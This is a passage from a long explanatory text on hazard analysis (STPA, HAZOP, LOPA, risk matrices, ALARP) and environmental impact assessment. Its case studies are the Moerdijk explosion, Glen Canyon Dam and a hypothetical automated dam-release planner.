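Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. In 1977 Shell had heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with an earlier catalyst and found no reaction, and it treated the liquid as inert from then on. Shell later adopted a different catalyst, and in 2011 the manufacturer of that catalyst changed its production process, which raised the hexavalent chromium content from 0.1 to 0.2 percent to as much as 5 percent. Hexavalent chromium compounds can supply the oxygen for a reaction with ethylbenzene. The safety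 data sheet gave the new figure, but Shell did not notice it, and a 2014 risk screening assumed that the catalyst's properties had not changed.

Nobody repeated the 1977 test. Shell had a programme of experiments to look for runaway reactions, which produce heat faster than it can escape. According to KIVI's *Boom what happened*, Shell's principal technical safety engineer, Marion den Hollander, explained that the programme left out this reaction because the company considered the liquid inert. The experiments therefore could not disprove that assumption.

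There had also been a warning in 2010, when the reactor at a similar Shell plant in Nanhai, China, reached 685°C while the plant was warming up. The operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not examine the operators' explanation. In 2019 a Dutch court fined Shell €2.5 million for the Moerdijk explosion and a later chemical leak at the site, as DutchNews' *Shell fined €2.5m over blast and leak at Moerdijk plant* (2019) reports.

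It is less clear that STPA would have prevented the explosion. Analysts who believed that the liquid was inert would not have written a scenario in which it reacted, and Leveson lists the hazard analysts' wrong mental model among the causes. But they could have seen that closing the gas outlet is dangerous whenever the pressure is rising, without knowing why it might rise. A HAZOP team could have reached the same conclusion by applying "no flow" to the outlet. No method would have found the hazard if the analysis had left out the warm-up, as Shell's 1997 design review did because the company considered it harmless.

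The accident supports the STAMP view that working devices can combine to cause a disaster. It also suggests that analysts should record what their conclusions depend on. Leveson proposes, for example, that checking for changes in the catalyst could have given an early warning.

### Probabilities and long lists

STPA gives no probabilities. It is a worst-case method, in which an unsafe control action stays on the list even if the system has a safeguard against it. The analysts can trace every scenario to a loss and rank the losses by severity, but that does not separate common scenarios from rare ones, so an owner with a limited budget will find it hard to decide what to fix first. At the dam, the planner's daily jump to 500 m³/s and a communications fault that occurs once in ten years could both drown an angler, so they would get the same severity ranking.

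Leveson and Thomas reply that the probabilities are often worthless. Software does not wear out at a known rate, people are bad at judging how likely unusual events are, and project teams have used low estimates to dismiss hazards with plausible causes. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

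Moerdijk gives this reply some support. While inspectors were assessing the design in 1997 and 1998, Shell repeatedly told them that a runaway reaction was impossible in these reactors. One occurred a month after the plant first started up in 1999. According to Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, Shell added temperature protection but did not revise its position. Still, this supports keeping unlikely hazards on the list more than it supports ignoring frequencies altogether. The dam's owner could count the planner's fast rises from a week of schedules.

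The lists can also get very long. Suppose the dam's analysts distinguish three river levels, four seasons, day and night, and whether people are likely to be in the water. That gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 contexts. With four types of unsafe control action, they have 192 questions to answer about a single command, and each combination they judge unsafe may need several scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a coarse diagram, in which a whole flight crew is one controller, and adding detail only where needed. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas argues for expressing STPA formally so that software can help with the work, check the results for gaps and contradictions, and generate requirements. Such software would help with the 192 questions, but people would still have to choose the river levels and seasons and decide which combinations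 are dangerous. A learned planner adds to the work because the analysts cannot read its control algorithm and have to infer from tests how it will respond in each context.

Leveson also reports that STPA has cost less than other standard techniques in the industries that compared them. But she acknowledges that cost comparisons with HAZOP are still needed and that very few scientific comparisons of the two methods exist.

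### Missing losses and physical paths

An STPA covers only the losses that people list and the control paths that the analysts draw. If the dam's owner lists drowned anglers and broken turbines but not dead fish, the table omits the second hazard and two of the four unsafe control actions (the missing replacement flow and the 16 hours at 50 m³/s), and no later step requires anyone to add them.

 

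Drawing the diagram also takes judgement. Yang, Di and colleagues, who apply STPA to automated driving, say that finding an appropriate control structure is a key challenge.

Leveson and Thomas answer that the steps correct one another. An unsafe control action that matches no hazard on the list suggests that a hazard is missing, and if an analyst mistakes a command for feedback, the scenarios usually reveal the same problem later. Someone considering 16 hours at 50 m³/s could find the missing hazard to the fish by thinking of the dry shallows, but that takes the same imagination that was lacking in the first step. Leveson and Thomas also describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". The four types cover the ways a command can be unsafe, but people still have to think of the contexts and losses.

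Physical paths are harder to add to a control structure. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not typically capture purely physical relationships, such as how close components are to each other or how a fire spreads. Many side effects spread through water, soil or air with no controller involved. The Moerdijk fire deposited copper and chromium outside the plant, and RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, still measured slightly raised concentrations two weeks later, though it found no risk to soil or drinking water. At the dam, STPA can lead the owner to a rate limit, but the owner needs a model of the river to work out which banks will slump and where the fish will strand.

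## How environmental impact assessment predicts effects

Environmental assessors routinely build models of rivers, soils and animal populations. They start with a proposed action and trace its effects outward, whether or not a controller is involved.

### The steps of an assessment

The first step is screening, in which an authority decides whether an action needs an assessment. In the United States, agencies exempt many routine actions by category. For other actions, an agency can write a short environmental assessment, which leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full environmental impact statement.

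In scoping, the agency decides which effects and alternatives to study, over what area and for how long. Specialists, other agencies and local people suggest effects, using checklists of the usual ones for that type of project. The assessors then do a baseline study, measuring the current environment and working out how it is already changing. At the hypothetical dam, they might count the fish and eggs in the shallows each season.

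Specialists next predict the effects of each alternative. A hydrologist might calculate the water level under each one, and a biologist would estimate how that level would affect the fish. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, report that specialists often rely heavily on professional judgement. When they use mathematical models, they often reveal too little about their assumptions for anyone to check the results.

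The assessors then propose mitigation. The best option is to drop the harmful part of the project, followed by scaling it down or redesigning it, then repairing the damage, and lastly creating or buying similar habitat elsewhere. Effects that remain after mitigation are called residual effects. For example, if the dam's owner accepted a limit of 50 m³/s an hour, waders would have more time to reach the bank, but the river could still rise and fall every day and dry out some of the eggs.

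The agency usually publishes a draft, invites public comment, revises the document and records its decision. The US act requires the agency to consider the harm but still allows it to choose a harmful alternative. In the last step, follow-up, someone checks whether the sponsor carried out the mitigation and whether the predictions came true. Ortolano and Shepherd found that few programmes required sponsors to carry out the mitigation, and three decades later *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)* (Retief, Bond and colleagues, 2026) still lists poor follow-up as a weakness. Assessments often start after the sponsor has made the main decisions, so they lead to mitigation much more often than to a different site or size.

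### The future with and without the action

An impact is the difference between two futures. If X is something people care about, such as the number of fish in a river, the impact at time t is

impact(t) = X with the action(t) − X without the action(t)

This differs from a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the invented dam's river holds 10,000 fish of one species, and warmer summers would reduce them to 8,000 in ten years even if the operators kept running the dam as before. With the planner, the number falls to 5,000. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the loss of all 5,000 fish to the planner, but the planner's impact is a loss of 3,000. Assessors can't observe either future when they write, and afterwards people can observe only one.

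The subtraction also removes anything that happens in both futures. If a drought would kill all the fish with or without the planner, the planner's impact on them is zero.

Assessors separate direct effects from indirect ones. A direct effect follows immediately from the action, as when a falling river strands a fish. An indirect effect comes through an intermediate change, often later or farther away. If the low flow kills algae, the insects that eat the algae decline, and then the fish that eat the insects decline too.

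A cumulative effect is the combined effect of the action being assessed and other past, present and expected actions. Suppose a second dam on a tributary also cuts its flow at night, and each dam lowers the river by 40 centimetres at a gravel bed where eggs lie under 60 centimetres of water. Separate assessments of the two dams could each correctly report no harm to the eggs, because either dam alone would leave them under water. Together, the dams lower the river by 80 centimetres, which exposes the eggs and kills them.

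### Matrices and causal chains

The best-known tool for finding effects is the Leopold matrix, which the hydrologist Luna Leopold and colleagues at the US Geological Survey (USGS) published in 1971. It lists 100 kinds of action across the top and 88 features of the environment down the side, giving 8,800 cells. The assessor marks each cell where an action could affect a feature, then scores the effect's magnitude and importance from 1 to 10. A small version for the dam planner, without the scores, might look like this:

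| | Fast rise in release | Fast fall in release | 16 hours at 50 m³/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the river | × | | |
| Fish and eggs in the shallows | | × | × |
| Riverbanks | | × | |
| Algae and insects on the riverbed | | × | × |

The matrix makes people consider combinations they might otherwise skip, but they have to choose the columns well. A single column labelled "generate power" would have hidden the difference between a steady release and a sudden one. A HAZOP team has the same trouble choosing properties.

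A matrix also does not show how an action produces an effect, so assessors draw causal chains. At the dam, the price falls, the planner cuts the release, the shallows drain, the eggs dry out and, some years later, there are fewer adult fish. Each link needs its own evidence. If a biologist is 80 percent confident in each of the four links and the errors are independent, confidence in the whole chain is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Indirect effects are therefore harder to predict than direct ones, even when every link is plausible.

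### Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River in Arizona upstream of the Grand Canyon, is a real case in which assessors studied an operating policy. The federal Bureau of Reclamation finished the dam in 1963, before the US act existed, so it filed no impact statement at the time on the dam's construction or operation. Congress had told the bureau to produce as much saleable power as practicable, and releases followed the demand for electricity. *Purpose of and Need for Action*, the opening chapter of the bureau's 1995 impact statement, gives the median daily swing in releases as about 340 to 450 m³/s, depending on the month, compared with 450 m³/s for the invented planner.

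The assessment resulted from a plan for a modest upgrade to the dam's existing generators. The bureau had also considered adding generators but ended that study in 1980 after the public objected. In 1982 it published a short assessment of the upgrade that found no significant impact. However, it agreed not to use the extra capacity until it had done a broad study of how the dam's operating pattern, then almost twenty years old, was already affecting the canyon.

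The first round of research fell in the three wettest years on record, so the scientists learned a lot about floods but little about daily swings in flow. In 1989 the Interior Secretary ordered a full impact statement. To get better data, the bureau ran a series of experimental releases from June 1990 to July 1991. Each lasted 14 days, with three days of steady low flow and eleven days of another steady or fluctuating flow.

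Scoping drew more than 17,000 comments. The bureau turned them into a list of issues with indicators it could predict, such as the probability that the riverbed would gain sand. The study concentrated on the river between the dam's reservoir, Lake Powell, and the next large reservoir, Lake Mead. It also covered air pollution from other power stations, because changes at the dam would alter how much those stations ran. The bureau excluded alternatives to the dam itself, and another agency separately assessed the marketing of the power. The bureau modified its preferred alternative after receiving more than 33,000 written comments on the draft.

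### Predictions about sand

The dam cut off about 95 percent of the river's historical sediment supply, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Geomorphology and Sediment* (2026). Tributaries below the dam now supply most of the sand for the canyon's sandbars. Rafters camp on these sandbars, and young fish shelter in the quiet water behind them.

High water lifts sand off the riverbed and drops it on the bars at a slope of about 26 degrees. When the river falls, water seeping out of the sand can make the slope collapse to about 11 degrees. Large daily swings in water level therefore build high bars but also erode them and carry sand away. Steady flows keep the sand in the river but leave most of it on the bed, so it doesn't build beaches.

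The bureau compared nine ways of running the dam, including no change. To predict the sand supply, it simulated 85 sequences of wet and dry years for each, based on river flows from 1906 to 1990, and counted how many ended with more sand on the bed. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Environmental Consequences*, another chapter of the 1995 statement, gives these results for the stretch most likely to lose sand:

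| Operating policy | Chance of more sand after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 41% |
| Smaller daily swings, with occasional high flows | 64% | 73% |
| Steady flow all year | 74% | 100% |

The falling figures in the first row show why a baseline has to be a forecast. If the bureau had compared each policy with the sandbars as they were in 1990, it would have missed the losses that were likely without a change in policy.

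In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Record of Decision, Operation of Glen Canyon Dam Final Environmental Impact Statement* (October 1996), the Interior Secretary chose the policy with smaller swings. It let the release rise by up to about 113 m³/s an hour but fall by only about 42. The bureau expected fast rises to have little or no effect on the sandbars, but expected fast falls to erode them. At the invented dam, the anglers would also need a strict limit on the rise.

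The bureau also began testing artificial floods. In the first, in spring 1996, it released about 1,270 m³/s for a week, and many sandbars grew within days. But USGS scientists later found that much of the new sand had come from the lower parts of existing bars, and that sand from the tributaries usually washed downstream within months. The bureau's 73 percent forecast covers 50 years, so it can't be checked yet, but it rested on the largely mistaken assumption that this sand would build up over years once the daily swings were smaller.

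The bureau therefore started timing floods to follow new deliveries of sand. These floods rebuild the bars, and ordinary releases then wear them down again. A second impact statement, in 2016, kept this approach for the next twenty years. St. George News' *Interior Department releases final impact statement for Glen Canyon Dam adaptive management* (2016) describes how river conditions were expected to improve while the dam met its obligations for water and power. The mitigation depended on the bureau deciding to run each flood. It ran floods in 2016, 2018 and 2023, but none in 2021, 2022, 2024 or 2025, although each of those years had enough new sand to trigger one, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026).

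### Predictions about fish

Before the dam, the river ranged from near freezing in winter to more than 27°C in late summer. Afterwards, the water came from deep in Lake Powell at about 8°C all year. This was too cold for the humpback chub, a native fish, to breed in the main river, so it depended on warm tributaries. The cold also stopped non-native warm-water fish from breeding in the main river, including some that eat young native fish.

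None of the nine policies changed the temperature of the water leaving the dam, but the Bureau of Reclamation noted that in a long drought the intakes would draw warmer water from nearer the reservoir's surface. It expected Lake Powell to be at or below half its capacity no more than 5 percent of the time, and the released water to warm by at most 3°F (about 1.7°C). It also warned that non-native fish from the reservoirs could establish themselves wherever the habitat suited them.

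In August 2026 Lake Powell was about 23 percent full and the river below the dam was about 20.5°C (Associated Press, 2026). This temperature is not exactly comparable with the forecast because water warms somewhat as it flows away from the dam, but a rise of about 12 degrees is far outside the forecast. Smallmouth bass, which live in the lake's warm upper water, now pass through the turbines, and by 2022 they were breeding below the dam.

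The bureau had described both the source of the invading fish and the warming, but it badly underestimated the warming. Comparing policies also made the problem easy to overlook. Lake Powell would have shrunk under every policy, so the predicted temperatures hardly differed from one policy to another. The assessment could rank the nine policies correctly and still poorly describe the river conditions the fish would live in.

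The Bureau of Reclamation's *Record of Decision for Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* (2024) supplemented the 2016 plan to deal with the bass and to use newer research on sand. The bureau could now mix cold water from deep outlets with the warmer water from the turbines, keeping the river at or below 15.5°C so that the bass would not spawn. The deep outlets have no turbines, so releasing water through them reduces electricity generation.

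The bureau tried the cold water in 2024, at a cost of $19 million, and in 2025, at a cost of $6.5 million, and found no young bass in either year. This is encouraging, but two years without a comparison river cannot show how many bass would have hatched otherwise. The cold water also does not stop adult fish from coming through the dam. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Nonnative Fish Strategic Plan* (2026), long-term prevention will also require limiting their passage.

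### Glen Canyon in 2026

In May 2026 the bureau's planning team proposed two more experiments. Most of the team supported another season of cold water, at an estimated cost of $24–25 million. Support was mixed for a 12-hour flood in June, which would have cost about $1.1 million at most.

In August the bureau refused the cold-water release because of "significant hydropower generation concerns", although the river had been above the temperature threshold for more than a month. Utilities said the release would have forced them to spend millions on replacement power, while a conservation group called the cold water the most effective defence against the bass. Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reports that the administration decided against ecological and recreational releases even though conditions had met the scientific thresholds.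 The decision was about who should pay for the remedy, even though the assessors had identified the harm and tested that remedy.

In a new impact statement on how it will run Glen Canyon and Hoover dams after 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) plans for critically low reservoirs and an expected drier future. For the same assessment, USGS's *Modeled smallmouth bass entrainment and population growth rates in the Colorado River* (2026) covers an effect that the bureau treated as minor in 1995. It estimates how many bass would pass through Glen Canyon Dam and how fast they would multiply from 2027 to 2060 under eight alternatives.

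On 2 December 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued the bureau and the US Fish and Wildlife Service over the new plans. The group claims in *Lawsuit Challenges Failure to Protect Grand Canyon’s Imperiled Fish* (2026) that the agencies failed to ensure necessary protection for the humpback chub and another native fish. The suit relies on the Endangered Species Act, which, unlike the impact assessment law, can prohibit federal actions that would jeopardise a listed species.

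### Would new control software trigger an assessment?

The US National Environmental Policy Act applies only if a federal agency has a decision to make, although a state law might apply without one. Most private hydroelectric dams in the United States need a federal licence, which may limit how fast the release of water can change. If the invented dam's licence contained such a limit, the owner would have to request an amendment before the planner could exceed it, and that request could trigger an assessment. If the licence required only that the release stay between 50 and 500 m³/s, the owner could probably install the planner without any assessment.

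Whether a change at a federal dam needs environmental review depends on whether it counts as routine operation. In 1990 a federal appeals court let the Bureau of Reclamation cut releases from Palisades Dam in Idaho during a drought without an impact statement, because the bureau had always adjusted the flow there and the court saw no new action. In 2012 the same court ruled that the yearly operating plans for Glen Canyon Dam needed no assessment either, since the bureau was applying rules it had already adopted. By this reasoning, an automated planner could be installed and set daily schedules without an assessment, as long as it stayed within the existing rules.

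An opponent could reasonably reply that the planner breaks with the past practice the court relied on in 1990, but the opponent would have to reconstruct the operators' unwritten limit from old flow records.

The European Union's environmental impact assessment directive applies to projects, which it defines as construction works, other installations or schemes, and other interventions in the natural surroundings and landscape. In a 2011 case about Brussels Airport, the EU Court of Justice held that renewing an operating permit is not a project if it involves no works or physical changes to the site. In 2019 it held that extending the operation of two Belgian nuclear reactors by ten years was a project, because the extension was inseparable from major upgrade works.

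New dispatch software on its own would therefore probably fall outside the directive. The EU's rules for protected habitats are broader. In 2018 the court held that grazing cattle and spreading fertiliser could count as projects under those rules, even without construction. If the hypothetical river were a protected site, a new release pattern might need an assessment of its effects on the species there.

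### How far the US law now reaches

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the US Supreme Court narrowed what courts can demand of an assessment. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had rejected the federal agency's impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, partly because it found that the agency had not adequately studied the extra oil drilling in Utah and the refining on the Gulf Coast.

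The Supreme Court reversed that judgment without dissent. It held that the agency did not have to assess drilling and refining, which were separate projects outside its authority. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far to follow a chain of effects and how much detail to give. An assessment may still have to cover effects of the project itself that occur later or far away. The court gave the example of runoff that enters a river and harms fish many miles downstream.

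In 2023 Congress amended the National Environmental Policy Act to add deadlines and page limits and to restrict the required analysis to reasonably foreseeable effects. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had guided all federal agencies since 1978, including their definition of cumulative effects. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and several no longer require public comment on a draft. Agencies can still study cumulative effects, but it is now harder to force them to.

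### Scoping the dam planner

Suppose that the invented dam's planner does get an assessment in the United States. The agency would have to decide which of these effects to study:

| Effect | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and eggs strand just below the dam | Included | Direct, immediate and easy to trace to the release |
| Riverbanks slump over ten years | Included if the study period is long enough | A one-year study might record only small cracks |
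| Anglers drown | Uncertain | The agency may leave public safety to the dam's engineers |
| An estuary 150 km away changes | Probably excluded | The daily wave flattens as it travels, though someone should check how much |
| Other power stations run at different hours | Possibly excluded | Other companies own them, and the agency may not regulate them |
| Eggs die because a second dam also cuts its flow | Uncertain | Neither owner causes the loss alone |
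| The reservoir shrinks in a drought | Excluded from the planner's impact | It happens with or without the planner |
| The turbines wear out sooner | Excluded | The owner bears the cost |

The row on anglers is the most worrying because both teams could miss the danger to them. Ortolano and Shepherd note that assessments often concentrate on physical and biological effects, although the field defines the environment more broadly. The environmental team could leave the anglers to the safety engineers, who could find that every release is within the written limits. At Glen Canyon, the bureau avoided this gap by including angler safety among its indicators.

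It is also hard to decide whether changes at other power stations count as effects of the planner. The planner generates the same total energy each day as a steady release of 200 m³/s, but it moves most of it into the eight expensive hours. Other stations would burn less fuel in those hours and more at other times. The Glen Canyon impact statement covered effects of this kind, but after *Seven County* a court would be less likely to require that an assessment include them.

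The agency must also decide what action to assess. A schedule based on this year's prices would soon be outdated, because the planner will change its releases whenever prices change. For Glen Canyon, the bureau defined each policy mainly by its limits, including the highest and lowest flow, the largest daily change and the fastest hourly change, so its forecasts could cover many schedules. If the agency did the same for the invented dam, it would have to assess jumps between 50 and 500 m³/s at any hour, because the owner's written limits allow them.

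## How the identified effects are weighed

The owner of the hypothetical dam has a long list of possible harms, such as stuck gates, drowned anglers and slumping banks, and can't fix everything at once. Safety engineers would rank the harms by how often each is likely to happen and how bad it would be. Environmental assessors would ask which effects are significant.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. A team places each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour shows whether the hazard's priority is high (red), medium (yellow) or low (green). The method is quick and needs little data, but it can rank hazards in the wrong order.

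*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that no choice of colours for the cells of a risk matrix can give all equal risks the same priority. If likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and risk is their product, points with equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a less likely event has to be more severe to carry the same risk. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so these curves cut across them.

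Cox then asked what a matrix could still achieve, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. This rules out a red cell next to a green cell, because the equal-risk curve through the middle of their shared edge would have some green points above it and some red points below. A risk that grows gradually should also pass through yellow between green and red, and equal risks should get the same colour, at least when that colour is red or green. Only one three-by-three matrix meets all these conditions. The cells in its lowest row and lowest column are green, the cell where its highest row and highest column meet is red, and the other three are yellow.

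Even that matrix can put a larger risk in a lower category. A hazard with likelihood 0.3 and severity 0.95 is green, although its risk (0.285) is more than twice that of a yellow hazard with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.35 (about 0.12).

The errors get worse when frequent events are mild and rare ones severe, which is common. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide both scales at 0.5, for hazards whose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates as medium, and its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.09. One with values of 0.4 and 0.35 rates as low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium risk in this set is smaller than every low one, so the owner would do better choosing between them at random than using the matrix. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, and estimates that a typical matrix can correctly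 and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A matrix can also fail to show what a planner has changed. If the top likelihood row in the dam's matrix is "more than once a year", a gate that sticks twice a year goes in the same row as a fast rise that happens 365 times a year.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the colours with numerical ranges and probability distributions, but people often use a matrix because they lack the numbers. In the comments at Eight to Late, Glen Alleman, who works on crewed spaceflight, describes a compromise in which engineers define each of five levels on both scales in specific technical terms. This makes the ratings less arbitrary, though the equal-risk curves still cut across the cells.

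### Tolerable risks and reasonable precautions

An owner can't tell from a ranking when to stop spending money on safety. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives numerical guidelines. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public whom an activity endangers for society's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, HSE normally requires further precautions only if they are reasonably practicable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

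The upper limits rarely decide a case because most industries keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work. HSE also has a guideline for disasters: the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this guideline from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not be valid for flooding from a burst dam.

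The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court judgment, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, applies this test to major-hazard sites through two questions: what more could the operator do, and why has it not done it? The guidance values a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Operators should be willing to spend more than the value of the benefit, by a factor that grows with the risk. The guidance mentions 10 as a suggested maximum but says it is unclear how the factor should grow.

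For the hypothetical dam, the two kinds of test give opposite results. The planner's best schedule earns $416,000 a day. If the release may change by at most 50 m³/s an hour, the best schedule earns $336,000, because more of the water must be released before and after the peak, when prices are lower. The rate limit therefore costs $80,000 a day, or about $29 million a year.

Suppose that the fast rises would kill one angler every ten years, and that preventing a death is worth $2 million. The limit is then worth $200,000 a year. Even multiplied by ten, that is far below $29 million, so the owner could call the cost grossly disproportionate. But if only 200 people fish there, each faces a 1 in 2,000 risk of death per year. That is five times HSE's maximum for the public, so the owner has to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

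HSE uses both tests because a comparison of costs and benefits doesn't limit the risk that one person has to bear. The owner might still avoid the $29 million cost with a cheaper measure, such as keeping people out of that stretch of river. This would protect the anglers but not the fish, whose value the calculation left out.

### Multiplying the safeguards

To compare a hazard with a numerical target, engineers estimate how often it will get past the safeguards. In process plants, they often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often an event that could cause an accident will occur, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails.

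Suppose that a turbine bearing at the dam can overheat and break apart. Its cooling pump fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm sounds, and the operators fail to respond one time in ten. An automatic trip then shuts the turbine down, and it fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of the accident is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or once in 10,000 years. If that is too often, the engineers can add another layer or install a better trip.

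The multiplication is valid only if the starting event and the layers are independent of one another, which is the first rule listed in the slides on the method from HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016). The layers were not independent at Taum Sauk, where a single renovation had disabled both systems that should have stopped the overfilling.

Real analyses often handle this badly. After a fuel depot exploded at Buncefield, north of London, in 2005, operators of similar sites sent layers of protection analthe (LOPA) studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven in detail. Most used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain. Some analysts split a starting event into several steps and multiplied the error probabilities as if the steps were independent, which could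 make the event look unrealistically rare. Only one study tested how the answer changed with an assumption. One company set a target of one in a million without stating which outcome it referred to. The reviewers took the submissions at face value and did not examine the sites. They approved of the usual recommendation to install high-integrity protection against overfilling.

### A safeguard that has to work every day

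The calculation for the bearing assumed that overheating would be rare. The human operators seldom ran the turbines at full flow for long, but the planner does so for eight hours a day. If this heats the bearing to its trip temperature every afternoon, the trip has to act every day, although the engineers chose it for a pump failure once in ten years.

Safety standards treat these as different modes of operation. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the definitions in IEC 61511, the standard for process plants. A safety function is in low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if it has to act more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. Lundteigen and colleagues describe LOPA as tailor-made for low demand.

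The trip's failure probability of 0.01 depends on how often staff test it. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year, and staff test it annually. A fault then goes undetected for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time. If the trip is rarely needed, that is also the probability that it fails when needed.

With daily demands, the first hot afternoon after the fault causes the accident, long before the annual test. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for a single-channel trip that covers both cases:

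H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

H is the yearly frequency of accidents, λ the trip's yearly rate of dangerous faults, D the number of demands a year that reach the trip, and T the time between tests in years. When D is small, H is close to the simple product. When D is large, H levels off at λ. For the bearing, λ is 0.02 and T is 1:

| Situation | Demands on the trip per year | Simple product | King's formula |
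|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump fails once in ten years | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Bearing overheats daily, operators catch nine in ten | 36.5 | 0.365 | 0.02 |
| Bearing overheats daily, operators ignore the alarm | 365 | 3.65 | 0.02 |

The accident rate rises 200-fold, from once in 10,000 years to once in 50. The operators' response to the alarm no longer matters, because even if they catch nine in ten demands, another arrives within days.

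The simple product overestimates the accident rate here, since a trip that breaks once in 50 years can't let through 3.65 accidents a year. King warns that companies using it may buy a better trip than they need. In one oil and gas project, engineers had expected few demands on a pressure safeguard until the operations staff told them to expect about 22 a year. Based on the simple product, they would have needed a trip in the second of the standard's four reliability classes, but the right formula showed that the first was enough.

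The greater danger for the dam is that nobody redoes the analysis. The version on file still assumes 0.1 starting events a year, because that was true when the engineers wrote it and because installing the planner changed neither the pump nor the trip.

More testing is not a realistic remedy. Lundteigen and colleagues analyse a flare system with 20 demands a year and a strict target, for which the low-demand method would require about 359 tests a year, enough to wear the equipment out. They suggest giving some credit for demands that the trip handles successfully, since each shows that the trip was working. That helps with monitoring, but without another safeguard, the first demand the trip fails to handle results in an accident. They also propose treating the failure of a high-demand trip as the starting event. For the bearing, the analysis would start at 0.02 a year, and to restore the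 original 0.0001, further safeguards could fail no more than once in 200 times.

The figure of 365 demands a year may be too high. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification for machine builders, counts only events that would cause harm if the safeguard did nothing, and the bearing might survive most hot afternoons without a trip. But even with only two such events a year, the formula gives about 0.013, still more than 100 times the original figure.

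The starting event is also no longer random. A pump can break on any day, but the planner runs the turbines hardest when power is expensive. If heatwaves push up the price, the bearing will be under most strain when the cooling water is warmest. An analyst who multiplied the chance of a full-power day by the chance of warm water would underestimate how often the two coincide. The owner could forbid schedules that come close to the trip temperature, or add protection that doesn't depend on the planner.

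### Judging significance

Environmental assessors can rarely reduce an effect to a frequency and a number of deaths. They usually consider its magnitude, the area it covers, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Suppose the dam planner strands 2 percent of the young fish along 3 kilometres of river each year, and the population would recover within a few seasons if the stranding stopped. Suppose the planner also causes 50 metres of riverbank to slump permanently. The stranding covers a larger area, but the slumping lasts longer, and no formula establishes which matters more.

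A threshold can make the judgement more consistent. The agency might call an effect on fish significant if more than 5 percent of the eggs die. Someone still has to justify the 5 percent, and two dams that each killed 4 percent could both pass even if together they exceeded the threshold.

Where there is no threshold, assessors rely on professional judgement, which depends partly on their outlook. Bond, Retief and colleagues point out in *Investigating communication of findings in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2024) that someone who wants to protect nature for its own sake may reject an impact that someone who trusts human ingenuity to solve environmental problems would accept. Readers may not notice which outlook shaped an impact statement, or even understand the statement. Bond and colleagues cite a study from Joliet, Illinois, in which 70 percent of 113 residents did no better than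 guessing when asked about the information in one.

Assessors make the final judgement after allowing for mitigation, which usually follows the order avoid, reduce, repair and compensate. The dam's owner could avoid stranding eggs by keeping the flow steady in the spawning season, or reduce the stranding by lowering the release slowly. The owner could also repair the harm by restocking the river, or compensate for it by paying for new spawning habitat elsewhere. Avoidance comes first because the later options let the harm happen and then depend on a remedy working. But the later options are often cheaper, so owners have little reason to follow the order unless someone checks that the remedies work.

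### How often assessors find a significant effect

In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020) examined how assessors make these judgements in practice. They read 68 recent statements from seven jurisdictions: British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. They counted the impacts using each statement's own classifications.

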